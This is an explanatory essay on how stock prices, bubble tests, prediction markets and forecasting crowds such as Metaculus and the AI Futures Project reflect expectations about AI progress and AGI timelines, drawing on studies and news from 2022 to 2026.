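
Reactions to news avoid some of these problems. Soon after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, investors seem to have decided that it was good for companies whose work AI could do. In *Generative AI and Firm Values* (2023), Eisfeldt, Schubert and Zhang estimated how much of each US company's work generative AI could do, based on its employees' jobs. In the two weeks after the release, shares in the companies where AI could do the most work beat shares in those where it could do the least by about 0.4 percentage points a day, or roughly 4% in total.

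A company whose employees do work that AI can do might save on wages or lose customers to a cheaper rival. On average, investors expected the savings to matter more, though results varied widely even within industries. Two weeks of trading after a single event can't show whether they were right.

The best-known market reaction came on January 27, 2025, when Nvidia's shares fell 17% and the company lost nearly $600 billion in market value, a one-day record. The Chinese company DeepSeek had released R1, a free model that performed nearly as well as the best American ones, and had reported very low training costs for the model R1 was based on. Investors worried that AI companies would need fewer chips.

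DeepSeek had published R1 a week before the shares fell, so the information was already public. The main change during that week was in how many people were paying attention. *Group Dynamics of Engagement with AI Topics on Bluesky* (Huynh, Tian and Rodríguez, 2026) tracked posts about five families of AI models on the social network Bluesky from January 2025 to August 2026. R1's launch produced the highest peak of the period, and discussion of DeepSeek then fell to a low level and stayed there.

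Retail investors bought the shares that professionals were selling. Their purchases of Nvidia exceeded their sales by about $560 million that day, a record at the time, according to Vanda. They turned out to be right about demand. Nvidia's data-center revenue grew by 68% over the next financial year, and in the latest quarter it was three times as high as in the quarter when R1 appeared. Cheaper models did not reduce total spending on chips, perhaps because they led people to use AI more.

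Investors who bought Nvidia shares at the close on the day of the sell-off, for about $118, and kept them had gained only about 17% by December 4, 2026. The shares were then slightly below their price on the last trading day before the sell-off, even though the company was earning far more. An investor could have judged the demand for AI chips almost perfectly for two years and made little money from it.

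The episode also shows why Nvidia's share price is a poor measure of AI progress. A cheap, capable and freely available model was good news for anyone hoping AI would spread quickly, and Nvidia's shares fell because of it.

### Software companies and calls for a slowdown

In early 2026, investors began to treat better AI as a threat to companies that sell software. Share prices of software and data companies dropped sharply in February, after Anthropic released tools that let its Claude models do legal work and other office tasks. This was nearly the opposite of investors' reaction to the release of ChatGPT, when they favored the companies most exposed to AI.

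The falls were large partly because so much of a growing company's value lies far in the future. The company in the earlier example, whose cash grows by 20% a year for five years and 4% a year after that, had a share price of $278. If investors decide that AI will make its cash shrink by 5% a year after the fifth year, the price drops to about $136, even though the five-year forecast is the same. Good results in the next few quarters therefore can't prove the sellers wrong, but they can still help individual companies. The Straits Times' *Wall Street records sharp drop as Nvidia sparks fresh AI worries* (2026) reports that shares of SentinelOne, which sells cybersecurity software, jumped on December 4 after it raised its revenue forecast.

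Software companies' share prices may be better evidence of beliefs about AI's abilities than Nvidia's share price, because they fall when investors think AI can do a particular kind of work. But they provide little evidence of timing. A fall could mean that investors expect AI to replace a product in two years or in ten, or only that they expect customers to use the threat of replacement to demand lower prices.

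In September 2026 Dario Amodei called for slower AI development, and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind backed the call. A slowdown would presumably reduce demand for chips, but Nvidia's share price suffered no lasting drop. The company was worth just over $5.4 trillion on August 27, according to The Brussels Times' *Nvidia gains $360 billion in market value* (2026), and almost $6 trillion by October 6.

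Investors may have doubted that governments would act, or may have expected the labs to keep buying chips to run existing models. Nvidia also approved another $150 billion of share buybacks in September, which could have hidden a negative reaction. One company's share price over six weeks is not enough to distinguish between these explanations.

News about people and paperwork has moved the shares at least as much as news about AI:

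| Date | Change in Nvidia's value | News |
|---|---|---|
| January 27, 2025 | −17% (nearly $600 billion) | DeepSeek's cheap model |
| August 27, 2026 | +7% at the opening ($360 billion) | Forecast of 70% revenue growth, when analysts expected 45% |
| Late November 2026 | More than +$950 billion in one day | Jensen Huang's return as chief executive |
| December 4, 2026 | −7.8% | Late quarterly report, a day after senators questioned Huang |

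The largest change in dollars came from a decision about who would run Nvidia. Sputnik's *Nvidia Market Cap Adds Almost $1Trln After Huang's Return* (2026) reports the change from trading data. Huang's leadership may affect how well Nvidia competes, but it can hardly have changed the date of transformative AI by much.

The fall on December 4 had to do with AI as well as the late report. OpenAI's revenue was running at about $50 billion a year at the end of November, roughly the same as two months earlier and nearly 20% below its internal target for the quarter, according to media reports cited by Xinhua. Shares in Broadcom, AMD and CoreWeave also fell sharply. *Nvidia and other AI stocks drag down Wall Street* (AP, 2026) reports that most US shares rose that day and attributes the fall in AI shares to doubts that AI will earn enough to justify the investment.

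Weak revenue at OpenAI doesn't necessarily mean weak demand for AI, because some customers may have switched to Anthropic, which was growing quickly in the months before. Traders who sold chip shares on the news seem to have assumed that the whole market was slowing. They had wrongly assumed the same after DeepSeek's release.

### Whether investors demand payment for AI risks

If a risk threatens many companies at once, investors can't avoid it by owning a variety of shares, so they should demand a higher return from the shares it would hurt most. *Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?* (Shen, 2026) tests whether investors do this for AI risks.

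Shen collected 7,787 *Wall Street Journal* articles about AI risks, published between 2016 and 2025. Such articles rose from 0.31% to 7.70% of the newspaper's coverage in that period. A program sorted them into topics, and Shen matched the relevant topics to categories in a catalog of AI risks maintained at MIT. Four categories had enough news to study: privacy and security, misinformation, malicious use, and social and environmental harm. For each one, Shen measured how strongly every company's shares responded to unexpected changes in the amount of news, then compared the later returns of shares that responded strongly with those of shares that didn't.

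Only misinformation showed a consistent effect. Shares that rose the most with misinformation news later earned 0.49% to 0.57% more a month (about 6–7% a year) than those that rose the least, after standard adjustments for risk. The effect was statistically significant in all 30 versions of one of the main tests. It also appeared in the years before ChatGPT, so the recent boom alone can't explain it.

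The label is misleading, however, because the biggest peaks in misinformation news came when governments acted on AI, for example when the European Union passed its AI Act or a US president issued an executive order. Shen suggests that these events made AI policy clearer. The affected shares do well when policy becomes clearer and badly when it is uncertain, and investors want a higher return for accepting that risk. On this reading, share prices reflect uncertainty about regulation, and there is little sign that investors worry about false information.

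The study provides no evidence about the most extreme risks. The MIT catalog has a category for failures of AI systems, including dangerous ones, but too few of the newspaper's recurring topics matched it for Shen to build a measure. Prices might reflect a fear of losing control of AI, but this method could not detect it.

Shen's results are also slight evidence against the theory that investors buy certain AI shares as insurance, expecting them to pay off when AI takes jobs. If investors did this, those shares should be expensive and earn lower returns afterwards. Shen found no reliable effect for social and environmental harm, the category that includes job losses. But the category also includes energy use and pollution, which affect different companies, so a real effect of job losses could have been diluted.

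## Bubble tests and the record of earlier technology booms

Valuing an AI company such as Nvidia requires guessing its future profits. Statistical bubble tests avoid some of this guesswork because most of them use only the company's past share prices.

### What a bubble test looks for

In a bubble, people pay more for a share than its future profits justify because they expect to sell it for even more, so the excess has to keep growing. Suppose a share is worth $100 and sells for $110, and each year there is a 20% chance that the excess will vanish. An investor who wants a 10% return needs the $10 excess to grow to $13.75 if it survives, because 80% of $13.75 is $11. If the underlying value grows by 4% a year and the excess survives, the price rises by 7% in the first year and 12% in the fifth, because the excess becomes a larger part of the price.

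The tests look for this acceleration using a simple model of the price:

*x*<sub>*t*</sub> = *μ* + *δx*<sub>*t*−1</sub> + *u*<sub>*t*</sub>

Here *x*<sub>*t*</sub> is today's price, *x*<sub>*t*−1</sub> is yesterday's, *μ* is a steady drift and *u*<sub>*t*</sub> is unpredictable news. If *δ* is 1, the price follows a random walk, and past rises don't affect the size of the next change. If *δ* is greater than 1, every rise makes the next expected rise larger. Researchers re-estimate *δ* as they add more data, and date the start of a bubble to when the estimate climbs further above 1 than it usually would for a random walk. The most widely used version, called PSY after the economists Phillips, Shi and Yu, also varies the starting date of the sample so it can find several bubbles in one series.

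A share price can also accelerate because profits are about to grow faster. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Technology Fundamentals and False Bubble Detection*, simulated a stock market without speculation, in which a new technology raised dividend growth for a while and then matured. Investors correctly expected these dividends and paid for them in advance. The PSY test should have raised a false alarm in 5% of the simulations, but it did so in 93% when applied to share prices and in 100% when applied to the ratio of prices to dividends.

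The tests also don't measure how overpriced a share is or predict when it will fall, and they can miss a price that is far too high but has stopped accelerating.

### Conflicting results for AI shares

Basele, Phillips and Shi (2025), in *Speculative bubbles in the recent AI boom*, applied the PSY test to data up to January 2025. They found bubbles from December 2022 onward in the Nasdaq index and in six of the "Magnificent Seven" stocks (Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and Tesla, but not Apple). Two papers from 2026 contradict their finding on the Nasdaq.

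Sarkar and Wells (2026) argue in *Is There an AI Bubble?* that older tests mistake volatile periods for bubbles because they assume that volatility is constant. They adjust for changing volatility and test daily prices of the Magnificent Seven and five other companies, mostly chipmakers. They count a signal as the start of a bubble only if it lasts at least two months.

| Company | Period flagged as a bubble |
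|---|---|
| Tesla | June 2020 to March 2021 |
| Nvidia | January to August 2024 |
| TSMC | From September 2025, still continuing when the data ended in 2026 |
| Alphabet | From October 2025, still continuing |
| Micron | From October 2025, still continuing |

For the period since 2022, the new test flags six of the 12 companies, compared with 11 under an older test. A random walk would exceed the new test's threshold about 10% of the time, so roughly one of the six could be a false alarm. The dates are also uncertain, since elsewhere in the paper Nvidia's bubble runs from November 2023 to September 2024. A bubble can also end under this test without a crash. Nvidia's shares were at $147 in November 2024, after both end dates, and at about $248 in October 2026.

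Chen and colleagues tried to remove the effect of technology before looking for a bubble. They measured how the Nasdaq moved with patents, productivity and investment in information technology between 2006 and 2019, then used that relationship to project the index's level from 2020 to 2025. The actual index averaged about 17% below the projection, and the gap showed no sign of a bubble.

This is weaker evidence than it seems. In the 2006–2019 data, a 1% increase in information technology investment was associated with a Nasdaq about 2.1% higher. If that relationship still held, a 20% increase in spending would justify a rise of nearly 50% in the index. If high share prices encouraged companies to build data centers, the spending would make those prices look reasonable. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this problem and say their result limits how large a bubble could be without ruling one out.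 The adjustment also did not change the result for the Nasdaq, because the ordinary PSY test had found no AI-era bubble in their data either.

The adjustment mattered more for single companies. Before it, the test flagged Microsoft, Alphabet, Tesla and Nvidia. Afterwards, it flagged only Tesla and Apple. The Apple result conflicts with the earlier finding of Basele and colleagues, who had seen signs of a bubble in every company except Apple. *From Innovation to Speculation*, a follow-up by Basele, Phillips and Shi (2026), still reports "clear signs of bubble exuberance" in most of the seven companies.

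With the technology adjustment, the test barely detects the dot-com bubble. It dates the bubble from December 1999 to March 2000, and misses it altogether under some reasonable changes to the method. Sarkar and Wells date the start of the bubble to April 1995. That date is too early to be useful to an investor, because the Nasdaq then rose about sixfold and never fell back to its April 1995 level, even at the bottom of the crash in 2002.

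### How a boom can end badly without a mania

In August 2026 five economists at the European Central Bank argued in *The AI boom* that share prices are likely to fall whether or not AI is a bubble (Andersson, Breckenfelder and colleagues, 2026). They based the argument on work by Ľuboš Pástor and Pietro Veronesi, who showed in 2009 how rational investors could make prices rise and then fall.

The rise comes from uncertainty. Suppose a share will pay $1 next year and investors want a return of 10%. If the payments are certain to grow by 4% a year, the share is worth $1/(0.10 − 0.04), or $16.67. If growth is equally likely to be 1% or 7%, it still averages 4%, but the share is worth either $11.11 or $33.33, an average of $22.22. Not knowing how good a technology will be makes its shares more valuable, because investors can lose only what they paid while the possible gains are very large. If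 investors later learn that growth will be 4%, the price drops by a quarter, even though they made no mistake in paying the higher price.

Prices can fall even if the technology succeeds. While few companies use a new technology, its failure would hurt only them, and investors can protect themselves by owning other shares too. Once the whole economy depends on it, owning other shares no longer protects them, so they want a higher return for the risk. If success raises the share's payment to $1.20 but investors now want 13% instead of 10%, the price falls from $16.67 to $13.33. On this account, AI shares might crash because AI had spread throughout the economy.

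Andersson and colleagues expect a deeper fall if investors have also been overconfident. Either way, several things could make the fall severe. Households in the euro area have about €440 billion in US technology shares, often through index funds, and may not realize how much of their money is in a few companies. When people withdraw money from a fund, the fund has to sell shares, which lowers prices and can prompt more withdrawals. Governments and central banks also have less room to respond than they had in 2000.

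They don't say when a correction will come, and they note that prices could first rise so far that even the corrected prices would be above today's level. Strong enough profit growth could also prevent a fall. Their historical examples are railways, electricity, radio and the internet, which all had famous crashes, so a fair test of the argument also has to include booms that ended quietly.

### What happened after industries doubled

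Greenwood, Shleifer and You (2018), in *Bubbles for Fama*, looked for every US industry since 1928 whose shares had at least doubled in two years and beaten the market by at least 100 percentage points. They found 40 cases. In 21 of them, the shares fell by 40% or more at some point in the next two years. The chance of such a crash in a randomly chosen two-year period is 14%, according to Advisor Perspectives' *Is it possible to identify bubbles* (2017).

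The chance of a crash rose steeply with the size of the boom. It was 20% after an industry had beaten the market by 50 percentage points, 53% after 100 points and 80% after 150. Yet average returns after the 40 booms were about the same as the market's, because the industries that didn't crash gained 46% over the next two years. Even in the industries that crashed, prices rose another 30% on average before they peaked.

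Software shares met the criteria three times:

| Date when software shares met the criteria | Return over the next year | Return over the next two years |
|---|---|---|
| August 1978 | +23% | +128% |
| October 1992 | +16% | +42% |
| March 1999 | +54% | −36% |

Software became more important after all three dates. Someone who treated the share price as a forecast of the technology would have concluded in 2001 that software had failed.

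Greenwood and colleagues also found that crashes were more likely when volatility was rising, companies were issuing many new shares, prices were accelerating and newer companies were outperforming older ones. Sales growth didn't help identify which US industries would crash, which weakens the common argument that AI shares are safe because revenue is rising. Some of these warning signs were visible in 2026. UnHerd (2026) describes how SpaceX sold shares to the public in June, about a week after the Nasdaq reached a record, and Anthropic's record listing followed in November.

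The 40 cases provide less evidence than their number suggests, because eight of the 21 crashes came from two periods, the late 1920s and the late 1990s. But in other countries, 53 of 107 similar booms ended in a crash, nearly the same proportion. Nvidia's shares fell roughly 40% between early October and December 4, 2026. A fall that large across a whole industry would count as a crash, but a single company's shares swing more than an industry's, and Nvidia had problems of its own.

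### When a name was enough

During the dot-com boom, some share prices didn't reflect any forecast. In 2001 Cooper, Dimitrov and Rau published a study of companies that had changed their names to include ".com" or something similar. Rau recounts in *Name Changes* that these companies' shares gained about 74% more than expected in the ten days around the announcement. The gain was similar whether or not the company did much business on the internet, and it didn't fade afterwards.

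After the crash, companies hurried to remove ".com" from their names, and their shares gained about 64% more than expected over 60 days. Some reaction is reasonable, because a new name can signal a new strategy. But a company that sold nothing online was no more likely to profit from the internet after renaming itself.

Large companies don't seem to get a ".com"-style reward for mentioning AI on their earnings calls, though such an effect would be easier to miss among small companies.

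### The internet boom after twenty years

In 2000 the Nasdaq 100, an index of the exchange's largest companies outside finance, cost 60 times its expected yearly profits, according to The Daily Upside's *Overenthusiastic or appropriately enthusiastic*. For investors to earn 10% a year at that price, assuming they received all the profits, profits had to grow by about 23% a year for nine years, to more than six times their starting level, and then by 4% a year.

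Optimists were right that the internet would matter. About 5% of the world's population was online in 1999, and more than half was by 2019. Share prices were also a fairly good guide at first. Chen and colleagues found that technology investment and patents could explain the Nasdaq's rise until about 1997, but that from 1998 prices rose more than these could explain.

In September 1999 the research firm Forrester forecast that Americans would spend $184 billion a year online by 2004. Official figures put the 2004 total at about $70 billion, and spending didn't pass $184 billion until 2011. The two counts don't cover exactly the same purchases, but the forecast was roughly seven years early, an error that is ruinous for a company that has borrowed to build for 2004. Telephone companies had laid far more optical fiber than anyone needed at the time, much of it with borrowed money. Wang and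 Chen (2026) point out in *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* that the fiber eventually proved useful, though the timing and the financing were often wrong.

**The winners.** Cisco made the equipment that directs traffic across the internet, so it was the picks-and-shovels investment of its day. Amazon was an online shop that lost money. At their peaks, investors valued Cisco at about 15 times as much as Amazon. Twenty years later, the two companies earned almost exactly the same profit:

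| | Cisco | Amazon |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly profit around the peak | $2.7 billion | Loss of $0.7 billion |
| Yearly profit in 2019 | $11.6 billion | $11.6 billion |
| Highest closing share price of the boom | $80 | $107 |
| Share price at the end of 2019 | $48 | $1,848 |

Cisco's profits more than quadrupled, but its share price went from over 200 times yearly profit in 2000 to about 18 times in 2019, so investors who bought at the top still lost 40% before dividends. Amazon's shareholders made 17 times their money, but only after the shares had fallen by more than 90%. Nobody could have bought Google or Facebook on the stock market in 1999, because Google didn't list its shares until 2004 and Facebook didn't yet exist.

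Investors who correctly predicted the internet's importance could still earn poor returns, even if they bought the whole Nasdaq index instead of trying to pick the winning companies. The index fell 78% from its peak in March 2000 to October 2002 and took until 2015 to recover. From the peak to the end of 2019, it gained about 3% a year before dividends.

### How far the comparison carries to AI

The best argument that AI differs from earlier technology booms is that its leading companies already make large profits. Between ChatGPT's release and November 2025, AI-related shares produced about 75% of the S&P 500's returns and 80% of its earnings growth (Euronews, 2025), so prices and profits rose largely in the same companies. The Irish Times' *The AI boom is not a bubble* (2026) accepts that much of the investment may earn poor returns. But it calls AI a boom that may turn into a bust, rather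 than a bubble, because there is little sign of the irrationality that defines one.

Nvidia's price strengthens this case. Cisco's investors lost money even as its profits grew, because they had paid more than 200 times yearly profit for their shares. Nvidia's shares cost about 13 times yearly profit in December 2026, so its profits would probably have to fall for investors to suffer a similar loss over two decades.

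The best counterargument is that Nvidia's profits could fall, because they come from a construction boom. Cisco was also highly profitable until its customers stopped building. Wang and Chen warn that when chips are scarce, customers may order more than they need, which inflates sales until supply catches up. A low share price relative to profits can therefore mean that investors expect the profits to shrink.

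AI equipment also wears out much sooner than optical fiber, which could sit unused in the ground until demand arrived. Chips bought seven years too early would be nearly worthless by the time anyone needed them. Suppose data-center owners buy $600 billion of equipment that lasts six years. Before paying for electricity and staff, they need to earn $100 billion a year to replace it and, at a 10% cost of capital, another $60 billion a year to finance it. If better chips make the equipment obsolete after three years, the total rises from $160 billion to $260 billion a year.

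Any bubble may also lie outside the companies that researchers can test. Wang and Chen ran no tests, but in their review they found the most bubble-like conditions among private AI developers, application companies with thin profits and speculative data-center projects. Most of these have no daily share price to test, while the chipmakers that researchers can test are among the companies with the most solid profits.

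People who know AI well can believe both that it will transform the economy and that it is a bubble. City AM's *AI bubble fears* quotes OpenAI's chairman, Bret Taylor, as saying both and predicting that many people will lose a lot of money.

If AI shares crash, the number of people and companies using AI, and how much they pay for it, will be a better guide to the technology than share prices. The Nasdaq lost more than three-quarters of its value between 2000 and 2002, but the proportion of American adults who used the internet rose from about half to about 60% over the same period.

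## Prediction markets and crowd forecasts of AI dates

Getting a date for transformative AI from share prices or bond yields requires a model, but on a prediction market people bet on the event itself. The usual contract pays $1 if something happens by a stated day and nothing if it doesn't. For someone who thinks the chance is 30%, the contract is worth 30 cents on average, so buying below that price or selling above it looks profitable to them. A price of 12 cents therefore means that traders put the chance at roughly 12%, at least when the deadline is near.

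Users bet real money on Kalshi and Polymarket and play money on Manifold. On Metaculus, which is not a market, users submit forecasts that the site scores for accuracy. According to the research group AI Impacts, Metaculus then uses a model to combine the forecasts, giving some users more weight than others.

### What the contracts pay for

Around April 2026, Kalshi's traders gave OpenAI a 15% chance of achieving artificial general intelligence (AGI) before 2027, 26% before 2028 and 44% before 2030, according to Solflare's *When will OpenAI achieve AGI?* The 2030 contract pays if "OpenAI announces that they have attained AGI" by December 31, 2029. The announcement doesn't have to be true, and the contract would pay nothing if Anthropic built AGI first and OpenAI announced nothing.

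Polymarket has a similar contract, which stood at 12% in early June 2026, according to ClearMarket's *Will OpenAI announce it has achieved AGI before 2027?* An earlier version, covering 2025, required an announcement by OpenAI or its official representative, with credible news reports as a second source. About 1,000 people traded a total of $358,000 on it, according to Struct's *OpenAI announces it has achieved AGI in 2025*. That is too little money to attract the professional traders who might correct a wrong price.

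Contracts on which company is ahead in AI are just as narrow. On October 13, 2026, Polymarket's traders gave Google a 70% chance of having the best AI model at the end of that month, Anthropic 23% and OpenAI less than 1% (吳, 2026, *AI模型競賽白熱化 谷歌十月稱霸預測市場*). A price below 1% is weak evidence about OpenAI's research, because a company can be one release away from the lead without having that model ready within 18 days.

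Kalshi's market on AI coding models shows how much a contract's exact terms matter. Each contract pays out if its company's model has the highest "Coding Average" on the website LiveBench at 10 a.m. Eastern time on December 31, 2026, even if the ranking is later corrected. In late August traders were offering nearly 60 cents for Anthropic, whose Claude Fable 5 was then in first place, according to 商傳媒's *AI編碼模型王座爭奪戰 Kalshi與專家對冠軍看法分歧* (2026). A panel of eight experts gave Anthropic only a 35.0% chance and OpenAI 36.7%, mainly because OpenAI had not yet released a specialized coding model in its newest series. The panel also gave a 9.5% chance to companies with no Kalshi contract. If one of them won, all nine contracts would expire worthless.

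Polymarket's contract on an AI crash has the strictest terms. According to the rules that ClearMarket reproduces, it pays only if at least three of a list of events occur "within 90 days of this market's specified timeframe". One event is Nvidia's shares closing 50% below their record high, and another is a large fund of chip shares closing 40% below its own record.

On October 10, Polymarket traders put the chance of a crash by the end of 2026 at 6%. The financial news site 24/7 Wall St. (2026), in *Polymarket puts a 6% chance on the AI bubble bursting this year*, described this as a 94% chance that "the AI trade holds through December". That was wrong, because AI shares could fall sharply without meeting the market's definition of a crash. By December 4 Nvidia's shares were about 44% below their early October price, and even that closing price would not have met the Nvidia condition, let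 alone two others. The blogger Scott Alexander complains that prediction markets are "constantly trying to screw you over by gaming resolution criteria" (Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*). In this case the terms were public, and the confusion came from a headline that omitted them.

### Why a five-year price is not a probability

Money in a prediction market usually earns no interest until the contract ends, which is why the election odds in Halperin's example stay wrong. For example, a contract might pay $1 if some AI milestone arrives within five years, when everyone well informed agrees that the chance is 5% and a safe bond pays 4% a year.

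At 4% annual interest, a dollar due in five years is worth 1/1.04<sup>5</sup>, or 82.2 cents, today. If "yes" has a 5% chance of paying out, a "yes" contract is therefore worth 4.1 cents and a "no" contract 78.1 cents. But one "yes" and one "no" together always pay $1, and the exchange requires their buyers to put up the whole dollar now, so if "yes" costs 15 cents, "no" costs 85.

| Price of "yes" | Cost of "no" | Average yearly return on "no" |
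|---|---|---|
| 5 cents | 95 cents | 0% |
| 10 cents | 90 cents | 1.1% |
| 15 cents | 85 cents | 2.2% |
| 21.9 cents | 78.1 cents | 4.0% |

A skeptic who knows that the chance is 5% expects to earn more from the bond than from betting on "no" until the price of "yes" reaches about 22 cents. Enthusiasts can therefore push the price to about four times the fair probability before anyone has a financial reason to bet against them. An exchange could solve this by paying 4% interest on money held in contracts. Without interest, the gap between the price and the fair probability shrinks as the deadline approaches, so the price can drift down for years even if nobody changes their mind about AI.

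Small traders tend to push prices in the same direction because long shots appeal to them. At 15 cents a share, $20 buys a chance at $133. Betting "no" is dull and takes much more money. Skeptics have to put up $5,667 to absorb $1,000 of "yes" purchases at that price.

The risk of catastrophe instead lowers the price of "yes" because, as AI Impacts points out, nobody can collect on a bet after human extinction. Suppose there is a 30% chance that AGI arrives by the deadline, and that everyone dies in a third of those cases. "Yes" then pays in 20% of possible futures, "no" pays in 70%, and everyone is dead in the remaining 10%. A trader who counts only the futures in which money is useful will value "yes" at 20/90, or 22 cents, even before allowing for interest. Since some of these biases raise the price and others lower it, subtracting a standard amount won't correct the price of a long-dated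 AI contract.

Metaculus avoids these problems because its users don't stake money, but they still have to wait a long time to be rewarded for a forecast about the distant future. The site's main AGI question is scheduled to close on December 24, 2199.

### What Metaculus means by general AI

In early December 2026, the median forecast for Metaculus' question *When will the first general AI system be devised* was April 15, 2030, based on about 1,900 forecasters. To count, a single system has to pass a two-hour conversation test, with text, images and audio, in which judges try hard to expose it as a machine. It also needs expert knowledge in many fields and enough robotic skill to assemble a model car from instructions.

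An older, looser Metaculus question is about "weakly general" AI. According to The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026*, the system must do things such as solve the math section of a US college entrance exam from a picture and explore all 24 rooms of the video game Montezuma's Revenge. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum post *6 year decrease of Metaculus AGI prediction* wrote in 2022 that AI could already almost do these tasks, and that doing them all would be far from enough to automate human work.

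A question about AI's office skills alone can have a much earlier date than one that also requires a robot to assemble a car. Suppose there is an 80% chance that AI passes the conversation and knowledge tests by 2030, and a 50% chance that robots can assemble the car by then. If the two are independent, the chance of both is 40%, so the median date for the office skills alone falls before 2030 and the median for the full question falls after it. The full question's date could therefore be years too late for an investor who cares about office jobs. At one point Metaculus users put weakly general AI at February 2027 and the stricter kind at July 2033, a gap of more than six years.

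Manifold copied the stricter question and its criteria, and in April 2026 its traders expected the system in 2036 (Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*). Metaculus users' forecast was then closer to 2032. Part of the gap arises because Manifold displays an average, which a small chance of a very late date raises, while Metaculus displays a median. Manifold's version also had only 23 traders. In a looser Manifold market with no robotics requirement, ten traders put the chance of AGI by 2030 at 50% (Manifold's *Will AI achieve AGI (Artificial General Intelligence) by 2030?*).

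### The median from 2022 to 2026

| When | Metaculus median for general AI |
|---|---|
| 2022 | Mid-2057 |
| 2023 | October 2031 |
| Between 2023 and early 2026 | April 2030 |
| February 26, 2026 | April 2033 |
| March 15, 2026 | September 2032 |
| Early December 2026 | April 2030 |

The first two dates come from The Decoder. The third comes from Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020) and dates from when the question had 1,499 forecasters. The February and March figures are in separate copies saved at Longterm Wiki.

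The median moved about 26 years closer in a single year, which included the release of ChatGPT. If the crowd had seen the progress coming, most of the change would have happened earlier. On the looser question, the crowd's median had even moved the wrong way, from 2032 in August 2020 to 2047 in October 2021, according to the Effective Altruism Forum discussion. A commenter there wondered whether people had grown tired of waiting for GPT-4.

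Forecasters may have moved before the important AI papers of spring 2022. In the LessWrong thread *Metaculus predicts weak AGI in 2 years and AGI in 10*, a commenter observed that the steep fall in the looser median seemed to start in December 2021, before those papers, and couldn't find an event to explain it. Another commenter extended the trend since the start of 2022, in which the date came 16 years closer every year, and calculated that AGI would arrive on Halloween 2023.

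The median also moved later by early 2026. Some of that shift is reasonable, because if forecasters learn nothing new and AGI doesn't arrive, they have to rule out the earliest dates, which pushes the median back. But AI beat most forecasts in 2025.

### How the crowds have scored

Nobody can score a forecast of AGI yet, but some shorter-term questions have resolved. In October 2026 the writer Benjamin Todd compared several groups' forecasts with what happened over 18 months (Todd (2026), *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*). Many of the forecasts came from LEAP, a panel run by the Forecasting Research Institute, which Todd joined in August 2025. The panel includes AI experts and superforecasters, who have unusually good records of forecasting geopolitical events.

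| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of hard mathematics | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd, higher than most) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd, well above average) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
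| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | 4% by the end of 2025 (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but also underestimated it. Leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, and Todd estimates that what they expected within six months took six to 18 months. This counts against dismissing executives' predictions as salesmanship, although Todd's comparison doesn't cover their forecasts about their own profits.

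The forecasts were furthest off in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median date for AI to solve a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, was about 2054. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, and by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems. Todd had given AI only a 7% chance of solving a famous problem by December 2027.

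A simple trend line would have been more accurate than most of these forecasters. AI progress sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 forecasters had to decide whether the faster trend would last. Todd's own forecasts often fell halfway between the old trend and the new one, but progress continued at the faster rate. Most forecasters correctly expected no large effect on output or employment by now.

Todd chose which forecasts to score and already expected AGI fairly soon, so his selection may favor that view. The misses are also closely related, since one run of fast progress produced nearly all of them. The forecasts he scored came from panels and surveys, and nobody seems to have published a comparable score for Kalshi's or Polymarket's AI contracts.

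In 2020, Metaculus asked its users to predict when top forecasters would expect AGI as of July 1, 2022. The crowd's final median was May 2035, but the answer turned out to be June 2030, and the crowd had put three-quarters of its probability on later dates (Metaculus' *As of July 1, 2022, when will top forecasters expect the first* (2020)). The crowd underestimated how quickly expert opinion would change, but it still scored better than a forecast spread evenly over all the possible dates would have.

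AI programs may soon replace these crowds on ordinary questions. Alexander reports that specialized AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans, and that general models such as ChatGPT and Claude are about six months behind the specialized ones. AI programs can also answer any question, whereas a market covers only the few that attract traders. It is still unknown how accurate they are on less conventional questions.

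### The AI Futures Project's dates

The AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, now expects major milestones much sooner than the crowds do. In its November 2026 forecast, all the forecasters think a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026, *Q3.5 Timelines Update*). The term means AI so good that a company would rather fire all its human researchers than give up the AI for a team of the best humans. The forecasters also give a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

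| Source | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | AI that can replace all human AI researchers | Probably in 2027 |
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% before 2028 |
| Kalshi, about April 2026 | OpenAI announces AGI | 44% before 2030 |
| Metaculus, December 2026 | General AI, including robotics | Median April 2030 |
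| LEAP panel, spring 2026 | AGI for non-physical work | Median 2050 |

The first forecast and Metaculus' are compatible, because an AI could excel at research in 2027 but be unable to build a model car until 2030. LEAP's forecast is much harder to reconcile with the second row. *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* (Lee, 2026) reports that LEAP's panel defines AGI as AI that outperforms the top 10% of experts on 90% of non-physical tasks at no more than five times the human cost. This standard is similar to the second row's, but the panel's median date is more than 20 years later.

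LEAP's members answered in April and May, before September's mathematics results, and similar panels have predicted slower progress than occurred on most questions that have resolved. The AI Futures Project also assumes that nobody deliberately slows AI down, while crowd forecasts include that possibility. If a milestone had a 60% chance without a slowdown, and there were a 25% chance of a slowdown that prevented it, the overall chance would be 45%.

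The venture capitalist Nathan Benaich ended the *State of AI Report 2026* with the prediction "AGI 2027", which matches the AI Futures Project's year. He gave no definition, as Lee points out, so nobody can score the prediction. The report grades its own predictions every year. Of the ten from 2025, it counted two as right, five as partly right and three as wrong.

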